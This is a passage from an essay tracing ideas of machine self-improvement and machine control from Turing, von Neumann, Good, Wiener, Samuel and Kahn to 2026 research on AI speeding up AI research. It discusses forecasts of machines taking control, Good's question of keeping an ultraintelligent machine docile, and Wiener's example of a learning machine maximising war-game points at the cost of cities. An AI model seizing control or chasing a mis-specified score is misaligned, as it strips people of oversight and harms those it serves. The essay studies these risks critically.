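The same paper compares minds to nuclear reactors, in reply to Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine does whatever people know how to order it to do. Turing admitted that someone might put an idea into a machine and get only a brief response, like the note of a piano string struck by a hammer. A small atomic pile, or reactor, behaves the same way. A neutron from outside splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, but too many escape for the reaction to last. If the pile is above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

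Whether the reaction stops depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. One neutron from outside leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … neutrons in all. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10 and the reaction stops. If *k* is 1.1, the total keeps growing, and the fiftieth generation alone contains about 117 neutrons.

Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a "smallish proportion" were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him definitely subcritical. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

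Turing didn't answer the question, and he described this analogy and the one after it as "recitations tending to produce belief". Even if the answer were yes, a supercritical machine need not be superhuman, because some people already have supercritical minds. Its ideas would multiply, but it would not get better at producing them. In the arithmetic above, *k* stays the same from one generation to the next, whereas a machine that improved itself would raise *k*.

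Turing came closer to the idea of machine self-improvement in a less famous passage. He wrote that a machine might help to write its own programs and predict the effects of changing its own structure. By observing the results of its behaviour, it could alter its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He expected this in the near future, but he did not claim that each improvement would make the next one easier.

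### The heretical theory

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio in about 1951. Most of the talk is about his earlier idea of educating a simple machine. A schoolmaster would teach it, while a mechanic kept it running and took no part in the lessons. The machine would store everything anyone had said to it and every move it had made in games such as chess. It would use indexes to find similar past situations and look up what it had done and what had happened next. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, to mark outcomes as good or bad.

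If the earlier cases conflicted, the machine could at first follow the majority. Turing expected that a well-educated machine would eventually investigate this rule too, and might find a much more sophisticated one.

He then asked his listeners to assume that such machines were possible and consider the consequences. Intellectuals would fear losing their jobs, but they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them to take control.

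A machine that never dies can keep adding to its experience, while much of what a person learns is lost at death. Machines that talk to each other can also share what they have learned. But this doesn't show that they would overtake people quickly, or that they would take control if they did. Turing gave his machines a kind of pleasure and pain without explaining why they would want control or how they would get it. For that step he cited a novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872).

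Butler's narrator visits a country that has destroyed most of its machinery because a scholar persuaded people that machines were evolving far faster than animals and would end up ruling humans. The scholar argued that machines can count as reproducing even though they need human help, since red clover needs bees and nobody denies that it reproduces. Butler had published an early version of the argument in 1863 as "Darwin among the Machines".

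Turing's mother remembered that he was fond of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He listed Butler's chapters on machines among the references in his 1950 paper. His picture of machines in control therefore came from a Victorian satire published more than seventy years before RAND was founded.

### Was he joking?

Read literally, Turing's remark is a forecast. He made a similar one in another BBC broadcast, in May 1951, saying that people would feel greatly humbled "as a species" even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. So "it would not take long" must mean not long after machines begin to think, which might be centuries away.

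Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, dismissed this part of the broadcasts as "comic-strip stuff". Bernardo Gonçalves thinks Turing was being ironic but had a serious point. In his reading, Turing was mocking intellectuals who guard their power, and hoped that learning machines would reduce them to ordinary people and spread power more evenly.

Gonçalves's best evidence is the lecture Turing gave in London in February 1947. Turing divided the people who would work with his planned computer into masters, who would write its programs, and servants, who would feed it cards. He expected the computer to take over both jobs eventually. But he said the masters might refuse to let it, and protect themselves with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report he added that intellectuals have more to lose than other people if machines become their rivals. The joke about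 intellectuals and their jobs in the *Heretical Theory* talk clearly belongs with these remarks.

Turing could have been ironic about his prediction and still believed it, and Gonçalves agrees that he thought his machines were possible. The remaining dispute is over whom the machines would overtake and whether Turing looked forward to it. Turing's phrase "as a species" is hard to read as meaning only professors. Gonçalves also has to infer Turing's hope of spreading power, because Turing predicted that the machines themselves would take control. The simplest explanation is that Turing believed the forecast and also enjoyed annoying people with it.

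### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Animals reproduce without getting simpler, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones, so complexity doesn't have to fall with each generation. It seems at first that it would fall with machines, because the builder apparently needs a complete description of the machine it is building and the equipment to build it, which should make the builder the more complicated of the two.

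Von Neumann answered this question in a lecture in Pasadena in 1948 and in a series at the University of Illinois in 1949. Ulam (1958), a friend of his for 25 years, traces his theory of automata to the ideas of Turing and of McCulloch and Pitts in the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. The theory did not come from RAND's work on strategy.

Von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with a coded description of some machine stored on a tape. It has three components:

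- The constructor reads a description and builds the machine described.
- The copier makes a second copy of the description without acting on it.
- The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the new description into the new machine and releases it.

These three components together form a machine *M*, and *d*(*X*) is the description of a machine *X*. Given a tape holding *d*(*X*), *M* builds *X* and gives it a copy of *d*(*X*). If the tape holds *d*(*M*), *M* reproduces by building another *M* that carries *d*(*M*), and the new machine can do the same.

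The machine uses one tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a pattern to copy. Because the copier duplicates the tape, the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever. Biologists later found that cells also use DNA both as instructions and as a pattern to copy.

The same method can produce a more complicated machine. If *M* is given the description *d*(*M* + *F*), where *F* is any extra device, it builds *M* + *F*, which carries *d*(*M* + *F*) and can reproduce itself with *F* included. Von Neumann proposed that random errors could supply new descriptions. An error in the part of the tape describing *F* would change the offspring and pass to later generations, as a mutation does. An error in the part describing *M* would usually end reproduction.

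Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. In the Illinois lectures he called this threshold a "critical size" and said that above it the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Turing had also taken his comparison from nuclear physics, and von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb.

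Von Neumann did not know where the threshold lay, and he had no exact measure of complexity. He used the word roughly to mean how much a thing can do, not how many parts it has. He left unfinished a detailed design for a self-reproducing pattern on a grid in which each square could be in any of 29 states. Arthur Burks, a colleague who had worked with him on computers, completed it and published it with the Illinois lectures in 1966.

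The theory doesn't require the machines to think. *F* could be a computer, but it could equally be a pair of scissors.

### What Ulam remembered

Von Neumann is associated with the "singularity" because of one sentence in Ulam's obituary of him. Just after reporting von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in science, Ulam recalls a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

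The sentence doesn't mention machines, and Ulam doesn't mention self-improving machines when he discusses computing and automata either. He had sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, in December 1957. The copy kept with the letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) has the same wording for his recollection of the conversation, so an editor didn't remove a mention of such machines from it.

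It isn't clear who came up with the word "singularity." Ulam put von Neumann's remark about losing interest in science in quotation marks, but not the one about the singularity. He didn't date the conversation or attribute the word to either himself or von Neumann.

Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. In the mathematics of complex numbers, it is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value. On the next page, Ulam writes that von Neumann used his knowledge of history to forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, but it can't extend a function to an essential singularity. If Ulam had both technical meanings in mind, he meant a point at which the past stops being a guide to the future. That would fit his phrase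 "as we know them" and leave open what causes the change.

Nuclear energy is a more likely cause than thinking machines. Ulam reports that von Neumann strongly believed nuclear energy would change society more than any earlier technological discovery. After the war, von Neumann also thought another calamity was extremely likely to come almost at once. Ulam was relieved that his friend had been wrong, and suggested that von Neumann had perhaps relied too much on game theory.

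Vernor Vinge, the writer who made "singularity" a name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, presented the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, and added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Others have been less careful and presented the words as von Neumann's own. Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that a Forbes article did this and dated the words 1958, the year after he died. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* introduces them with "Here's what he said".

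O'Sullivan changes the content as well as the speaker. He writes that Ulam recalled von Neumann speaking of a singularity in which machines "could improve their own design" and rapidly reach superhuman capability, but Ulam did not recall this. The Illinois lectures would have supported O'Sullivan's case better, because in them von Neumann did describe machines building more capable machines.

### Acceleration, reproduction and improvement

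Even the Illinois lectures would not fully support O'Sullivan's version, because accelerating technology, self-reproduction and self-improvement are different things, and each can happen without the others. Technology can accelerate while people do all the inventing. If a machine and all its descendants each make one copy a day, there will be 1,024 machines after ten days, but they may all be no more capable than the first. Samuel's checkers program improved its own play without building anything.

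In von Neumann's scheme, a machine that improved its own design would have to write *d*(*M* + *F*) itself, choosing an *F* that made its successor better. Runaway improvement would also require the successor to be better at choosing the next *F*. Von Neumann left the changes to chance. Turing imagined a machine that changed its own programs on purpose, but he gave no reason to expect each change to make the next one easier.

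## How does I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion work?

The British mathematician and statistician I. J. Good built his argument on the premise that designing machines takes thought. A machine that thinks better than people should therefore also be better at designing machines, a step that Turing and von Neumann had left out.

### A lecture and a paper

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) contains an early version of the argument. Good delivered it as a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, and IBM printed it the following June. Most of it is about perceptrons, networks of artificial nerve cells that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes. Good wasn't very impressed. He noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and he listed a good name and a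 lot of publicity among Rosenblatt's contributions.

In the last two paragraphs, Good supposes that someone has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Its owners could then use it to design a better one, and Good says an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. This might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good considers it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

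Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size", the term Turing had used for his atomic pile. If so, people would go very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many. Good valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

The better-known version appears in Good's 1965 paper. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough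 to tell them how to keep it under control.

The two versions treat control differently. In the lecture, people give the machines an aim. In the paper, people ask the machine how to control it, so they would have to trust its advice before they had any control. The paper's conclusions repeat the line about the last invention but leave out the condition.

In the lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1988. In the paper, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one had built one by then.

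### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the 1965 argument looks like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
3. The machine will design one better than itself, which will then do the same.
4. These improvements will be large and fast enough to leave human intelligence far behind.

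Good treated the first premise largely as a question of money. He reckoned that simulating a whole person with artificial neurons at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion. To weigh this against the machine's value, he borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". But he doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million.

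The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought that if someone could build one, it was fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

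Good didn't explain why doubling the cost would be enough. Twice the hardware might run two ordinary minds, or one ordinary mind twice as fast, and neither would far surpass the cleverest person. His figures for animals don't settle whether more hardware would produce much more intelligence. He said that chimpanzees have almost as many neurons in the cortex as people, so a small difference in size can go with a large difference in ability. But he also said that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and he could only joke that some of them might be ultraintelligent.

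Good has a better reply based on speed. He expected computers to have pulse rates perhaps a million times the brain's. A machine that thought like a person, only a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. However, the brain does many things at once, and a computer that did them one at a time would need much of its extra speed just to match the brain.

The second premise follows from the definition only when the machine is compared with individuals. A machine that outdoes any one engineer might still do worse than the large team that built it, which could draw on decades of other people's work. Good could reply that many copies of the machine could work together, though his first machine would be very expensive to copy. If the machines do outperform the whole team, the argument becomes much stronger, because the team's best design was this machine and a better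 designer should be able to improve on it.

The third premise also requires the machine to do the design work. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This removes one motive for refusing, but people could still forbid the work or withhold the equipment.

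### How large the gains have to be

Even if every machine designs a better one, the fourth premise may be false. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1 on some scale, and each new generation improves on the last by a fraction *g*. After *n* generations, capability is

(1 + *g*₁)(1 + *g*₂) … (1 + *g*ₙ).

The result depends on what happens to the gains.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
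|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 13,781 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.67 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving each time) | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |

If the gains halve, every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever 22% better than the first. The values in the middle row grow without limit, but too slowly to count as an explosion, reaching only about 4.2 after a million generations.

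The time each generation takes matters too. Suppose the gains stay at 10%, the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations then fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and capability becomes infinite by the end. But with one minute left, the machines have completed 20 generations and are only 6.7 times as capable as the first. Almost all the growth comes in the last minute, when nobody could build or test machines fast enough to keep to this schedule. If no generation can take less than a day, capability never becomes infinite, though at 10% a day it still doubles about once a week.

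Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. He needed a reason to expect that the gains wouldn't shrink. In his lecture, he defined learning as improving a procedure in the light of experience, and "learning of type II" as improving the method of improvement. A machine capable of type II learning might keep its gains from shrinking, but Good used the idea to speculate about the layers of the brain's cortex and didn't connect it with the explosion.

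### AI in AI research

Economists have now put Good's fourth premise into a form that researchers could test with AI companies' data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it may not if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

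Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train an equally capable AI. Higher efficiency affects later progress directly, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. It also works indirectly, because it makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find new improvements. The model measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computing if

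direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on progress) > 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4, that 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up progress by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If 1% more capability sped up progress by 1% instead, the total would be 1.2 and the growth rate would rise.

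Neither total will necessarily last. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate alone, which would not produce the machine Good described, one that surpasses people at everything.

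Using the data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that an acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%, and rising. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and wrote in a note METR (2026) published in July that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

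METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

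Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is also tentative. Staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

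Outsiders can't examine much of this evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other companies go faster. He also relayed METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

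So AI is probably speeding up AI research well before anyone has built an ultraintelligent machine. This fits Good's expectation that, until then, people working closely with machines would achieve the best intellectual results. But we can't tell from a doubled rate of progress which row of the table applies, because the rate could stay at that level or keep rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", which is analogous to the number of new neutrons in Turing's pile. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. A system can pass that point before the acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid below it.

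METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong. That extrapolation assumes the gains will hold up, which is the premise in dispute.

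### Good's machine

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large neural network, and the AI systems in METR's assessment are neural networks. His 1965 paper is more than 50 pages long, and the intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of it. Much of the rest is about how a brain or an artificial network might store memories and meanings.

Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a concept corresponds to activity in a large group of nerve cells, which Hebb called a cell assembly. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, that each belong to several assemblies. After an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active for a few seconds and make related assemblies more likely to fire. Good used this to explain how one thought brings another to mind.

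The machine would learn through reward and punishment, much like Turing's child machine. Each artificial connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. If a connection contributed to a success, its strength would have a small chance of rising one step, and if it went unused for long enough, a small chance of falling. Good kept these chances small because the machine would not be useful if the strengths changed too quickly. He suggested making the connections out of tiny radio transmitters and receivers, which would be tuned more accurately to make a connection stronger.

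Good thought the machine would need to store meanings because doing so would save space. Suppose people can express each idea in 100 different sentences. A machine that stored sentences would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two ideas, while one that stored meanings would need only one.

This approach differed from that of Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, for which people wrote down the rules for handling symbols. In his lecture, Good also supported work on mechanising logic and chess. He guessed that an efficient machine would combine an ordinary computer with partly random networks. The computer would handle the kinds of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the networks would handle the rest.

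### Codebreaking, probability and the cost of thinking

Good had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, where he worked with Turing. Codebreakers there scored a guess by adding up the evidence for it. If a clue is twice as likely when the guess is right as when it is wrong, it doubles the odds, and two such independent clues multiply them by four. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Good called the result the weight of evidence:

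log [*P*(clue if the guess is right) / *P*(clue if the guess is wrong)].

Good made this part of a general theory of reasoning based on Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. In the 1965 paper he used it to represent the meaning of a statement, by comparing how likely each next thought is after someone hears the statement with how likely it is after they hear its denial.

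Good's theory of choice was closer to RAND's. He described rationality as maximising expected utility, the standard that von Neumann and Morgenstern had justified, but subtracted the expected cost of handling information, including thinking. If another hour's thought would improve a decision by 3 units of utility but cost 5, a rational person should stop. Good thus kept optimisation, which Simon had given up because of the limits on thinking.

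Good therefore brought together both senses of calculation, computation in his neural machine and optimisation in his account of rational choice, with little visible help from RAND. The cover of the 1958 lecture names the Royal Naval Scientific Service. In the early 1960s he worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advised the US Defense Department, and he thanks a typist there in the 1965 paper. By the time it came out he was at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Most of his Cold War career was in British government science and American defence work outside RAND. In the lecture, he does credit an "Ed. Quade", who may have been the RAND mathematician Edward Quade, for a reference to a biophysics paper.

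There is also little evidence for O'Sullivan's statement that Good refined an argument of von Neumann's. The lecture cites von Neumann, but for his work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The 1965 paper doesn't list von Neumann, Turing, Newell or Simon in its references. For the intelligence explosion, Good cites three earlier works, all his own. The first is a 1951 review of a book by Hartree, Turing's opponent in the argument about electronic brains. Good could have taken "critical size" from Turing's 1950 paper, which was in print, whereas von Neumann's Illinois lectures weren't published until 1966.

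### Why survival was supposed to depend on it

The 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good says only briefly why. The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he writes, and machines might solve the problems they created as well as those "created by microbes and men". He doesn't mention nuclear war here, but it was the most obvious problem made by people. He gave the first of the talks behind the paper in Los Angeles in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis may help to explain the paper's urgency, but not the idea of an explosion, which Good had already described in 1958.

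The word "early" makes sense if the danger adds up over time. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years and a 61% chance of lasting 50. A machine that ended the risk would be worth much more after 20 years than after 50.

But Good knew the machine could also be a catastrophe. He mentioned extermination in 1958, and wrote in 1965 that the human race might become redundant. Suppose a machine built after 20 years has a 40% chance of destroying humanity, and 30 more years of research would cut that to 5%. Including the chance of surviving until the machine is built, humanity's chance of survival is 0.82 × 0.6, or about 49%, if people build it early, and 0.61 × 0.95, or about 57%, if they wait. If waiting reduced the machine's danger by a small enough amount, building early would be better. Good did not estimate either danger, or how much waiting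 would reduce the danger from the machine.

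## What did contemporaries fear from machines that calculate strategy?

Good described a danger that would begin with a machine cleverer than any person. Ten years before his lecture at IBM, the French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle had described one that required only a government with much better information than its citizens.

### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle, who had trained in mathematical logic according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in Le Monde on 28 December 1948. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group opposed to digital surveillance, reprints the review. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect facts about such things as production and markets. It would use these facts and the average psychology of the population to predict the probable results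 of each policy open to the state.

He thought this possible in principle because politics resembles one of von Neumann's games, though with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every part of the game. The state could then make everyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan. Suppose a factory would earn 10 by acting independently and 2 by following the plan. If the state can foresee any departure and redirect credit and supplies so that the factory would lose 20 instead, the factory will follow the plan without police enforcement.

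Dubarle didn't expect the machine soon. It would need enormous amounts of information, and the rules of the political game change during play because people react to the results. Gallup had just failed to predict Truman's re-election. Dubarle thought predictions would be stable only if most people didn't understand the game or agreed to trust a few leaders. He feared a worldwide state that kept the masses statistically happy and was worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

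When Dubarle wrote this, France had no computer. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that Dubarle missed the idea of a universal machine and lumped digital calculators together with analogue devices for aiming anti-aircraft guns. This mistake hardly affects his political argument, which depends on how much the state knows, not on how it calculates. He said much less about which goals the state would pursue. A governing machine that met the conditions of Arrow's theorem, which came soon afterwards, would have to follow one person's ranking of the options, which is close to what Dubarle feared. Despite this fear, he took part in a Paris seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems in the early 1960s.

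Wiener discussed the review in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought the machine far too crude to take control by itself. He feared that a small group would use it to control everyone else, or that politicians would govern as narrowly as if a machine had designed their methods. In a 1952 paper, he still described the dangers as "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) later reviewed that paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

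One of those shortcomings was the wish to avoid blame. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener compared it to the motive for giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. He expected the official who pressed the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way, by placing the responsibility on a machine.

### The monkey's paw

By 1960 Wiener was worried about the machines as well as their owners. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* he argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. His main example was a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer.

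Wiener's first concern was speed. Given enough time, people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but that doesn't help if the machine has already finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. Wiener also compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum production may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

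The bottle factory's second fault is that maximum production was never what the owner wanted. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A father uses a magic paw to wish for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they can't interrupt should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

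He thought it quite likely that someone would use a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, so what it learned would depend on how the games scored victory. For example, a game might award a point for every enemy base destroyed and deduct a point for every base lost.

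| Plan | Enemy bases destroyed | Own bases lost | Points | Own cities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited strike | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| All-out attack | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

A machine that learns to maximise points in a war game will choose an all-out attack if that plan scores highest, even if it destroys cities that the score leaves out. More practice makes this worse, because a less skilled machine might miss that plan and do less harm. Wiener warned that such a machine could win on points while sacrificing everything its owners cared about, including their country's survival.

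The danger Wiener described requires only a badly stated goal and a machine that acts before anyone can correct it, not a superhuman intellect. He expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, and he wrote that machines can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, depends on a long series of improvements that don't shrink too quickly.

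Wiener and Good also disagreed about how much good intentions would help. Good wanted machines to aim to serve human beings, but Wiener thought the hard part was stating that aim correctly. He compared the wish for a docile machine, which Good later shared, to a master's wish for a slave who is both intelligent and obedient. In his view, the master can't completely have both. He advised that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance, which might mean putting new powers to use more slowly.

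### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence, published a rebuttal in Science that September. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. The dispute reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 headline reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over.

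Samuel was right that his program had no will, but a machine can do harm without one, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner by making too many bottles. Wiener invited Samuel's objection by comparing machines to slaves and citing Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would rule people. He also exaggerated when he wrote that checkers programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could turn his program off whenever he liked, and with more practice he could beat it again.

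Wiener had a much stronger case than Samuel on whether anything new can come out of a machine. Samuel had written the rule for adjusting the weights in his program's scoring formula, but the final weights came from the games the program played, as Ashby had argued they would. Wiener replied in his 1963 book that a designer can build in a machine's habits without foreseeing them. If Samuel had foreseen them all, he should have beaten the program easily, but for a while he kept losing to it. Samuel could still say, correctly, that the result followed from what he had put in, but that doesn't much help someone who has to know what a machine will do before it does it.

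With the phrase "subsidiary intentions", Samuel concedes most of what Wiener needed for his argument. The machine in the table sacrifices 40 cities because of its scoring rule, although nobody tells it to. Samuel had dealt with a harmless version of this problem when he had to specify in his program that having more pieces was good. The programmer intends the machine's actions only in the sense that the father in the story intended to receive £200.

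Samuel returned to the subject in 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death, and called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and "largely unjustified". He had found one real mistake, Wiener's belief in 1952 that computers would always be severely limited because they could not match the brain's compactness. By 1981 manufacturers were promising a million circuit elements on a square centimetre of chip. But the good that computers had done by then couldn't settle the argument about war, because Wiener had warned about what would follow from giving a fast learning machine an irreversible decision, and no government had put one in charge of a nuclear war.

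### Kahn's doomsday machine

Wiener feared that people would be unable to stop a machine in time. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn of RAND described an imaginary doomsday machine that would be valuable only because nobody could stop it. It would destroy all human life automatically if an enemy attacked, and it would need only sensors and a rule to do so, not intelligence.

In theory it solves a problem with deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Suppose an attack would cost the victim 60, and hitting back would provoke a further strike that costs another 10. Once the attack has happened, a victim who calculates will not hit back. Suppose also that the attacker gains 5 if there is no retaliation and loses 100 if there is. An attacker who expects the victim to calculate will therefore attack. A machine that always retaliates removes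 the victim's choice, so the attacker now expects to lose 100 and stays at home. The victim has become safer by giving up an option. (The enemy has to know about the machine, which is the joke in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union builds one and hasn't yet announced it.)

Kahn rejected the doomsday machine. The case against it starts with the possibility that deterrence fails because of a false alarm, a technical fault or a leader who doesn't believe the threat. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary nuclear forces leave a 1% chance each year of a war that kills 200 million people, while the machine cuts the yearly chance of disaster to 0.1% but would kill all 3 billion people then alive. The expected deaths are 2 million a year without the machine and 3 million with it. The machine is therefore the worse choice even though it prevents nine wars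 out of ten, and even before counting anyone who would have been born later. It would have to make disaster 15 times less likely to break even.

Many readers found Kahn's own calculations monstrous. An opinion piece in Common Dreams recounts that he estimated a war with the Soviet Union might kill as many as 160 million Americans, yet still expected most survivors and their descendants to lead normal and happy lives. The science writer James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". Counting deaths in this way appalled Newman, but it also provides a clear argument against the doomsday machine, which a strategist who looked only at the chance of preventing war might have recommended.

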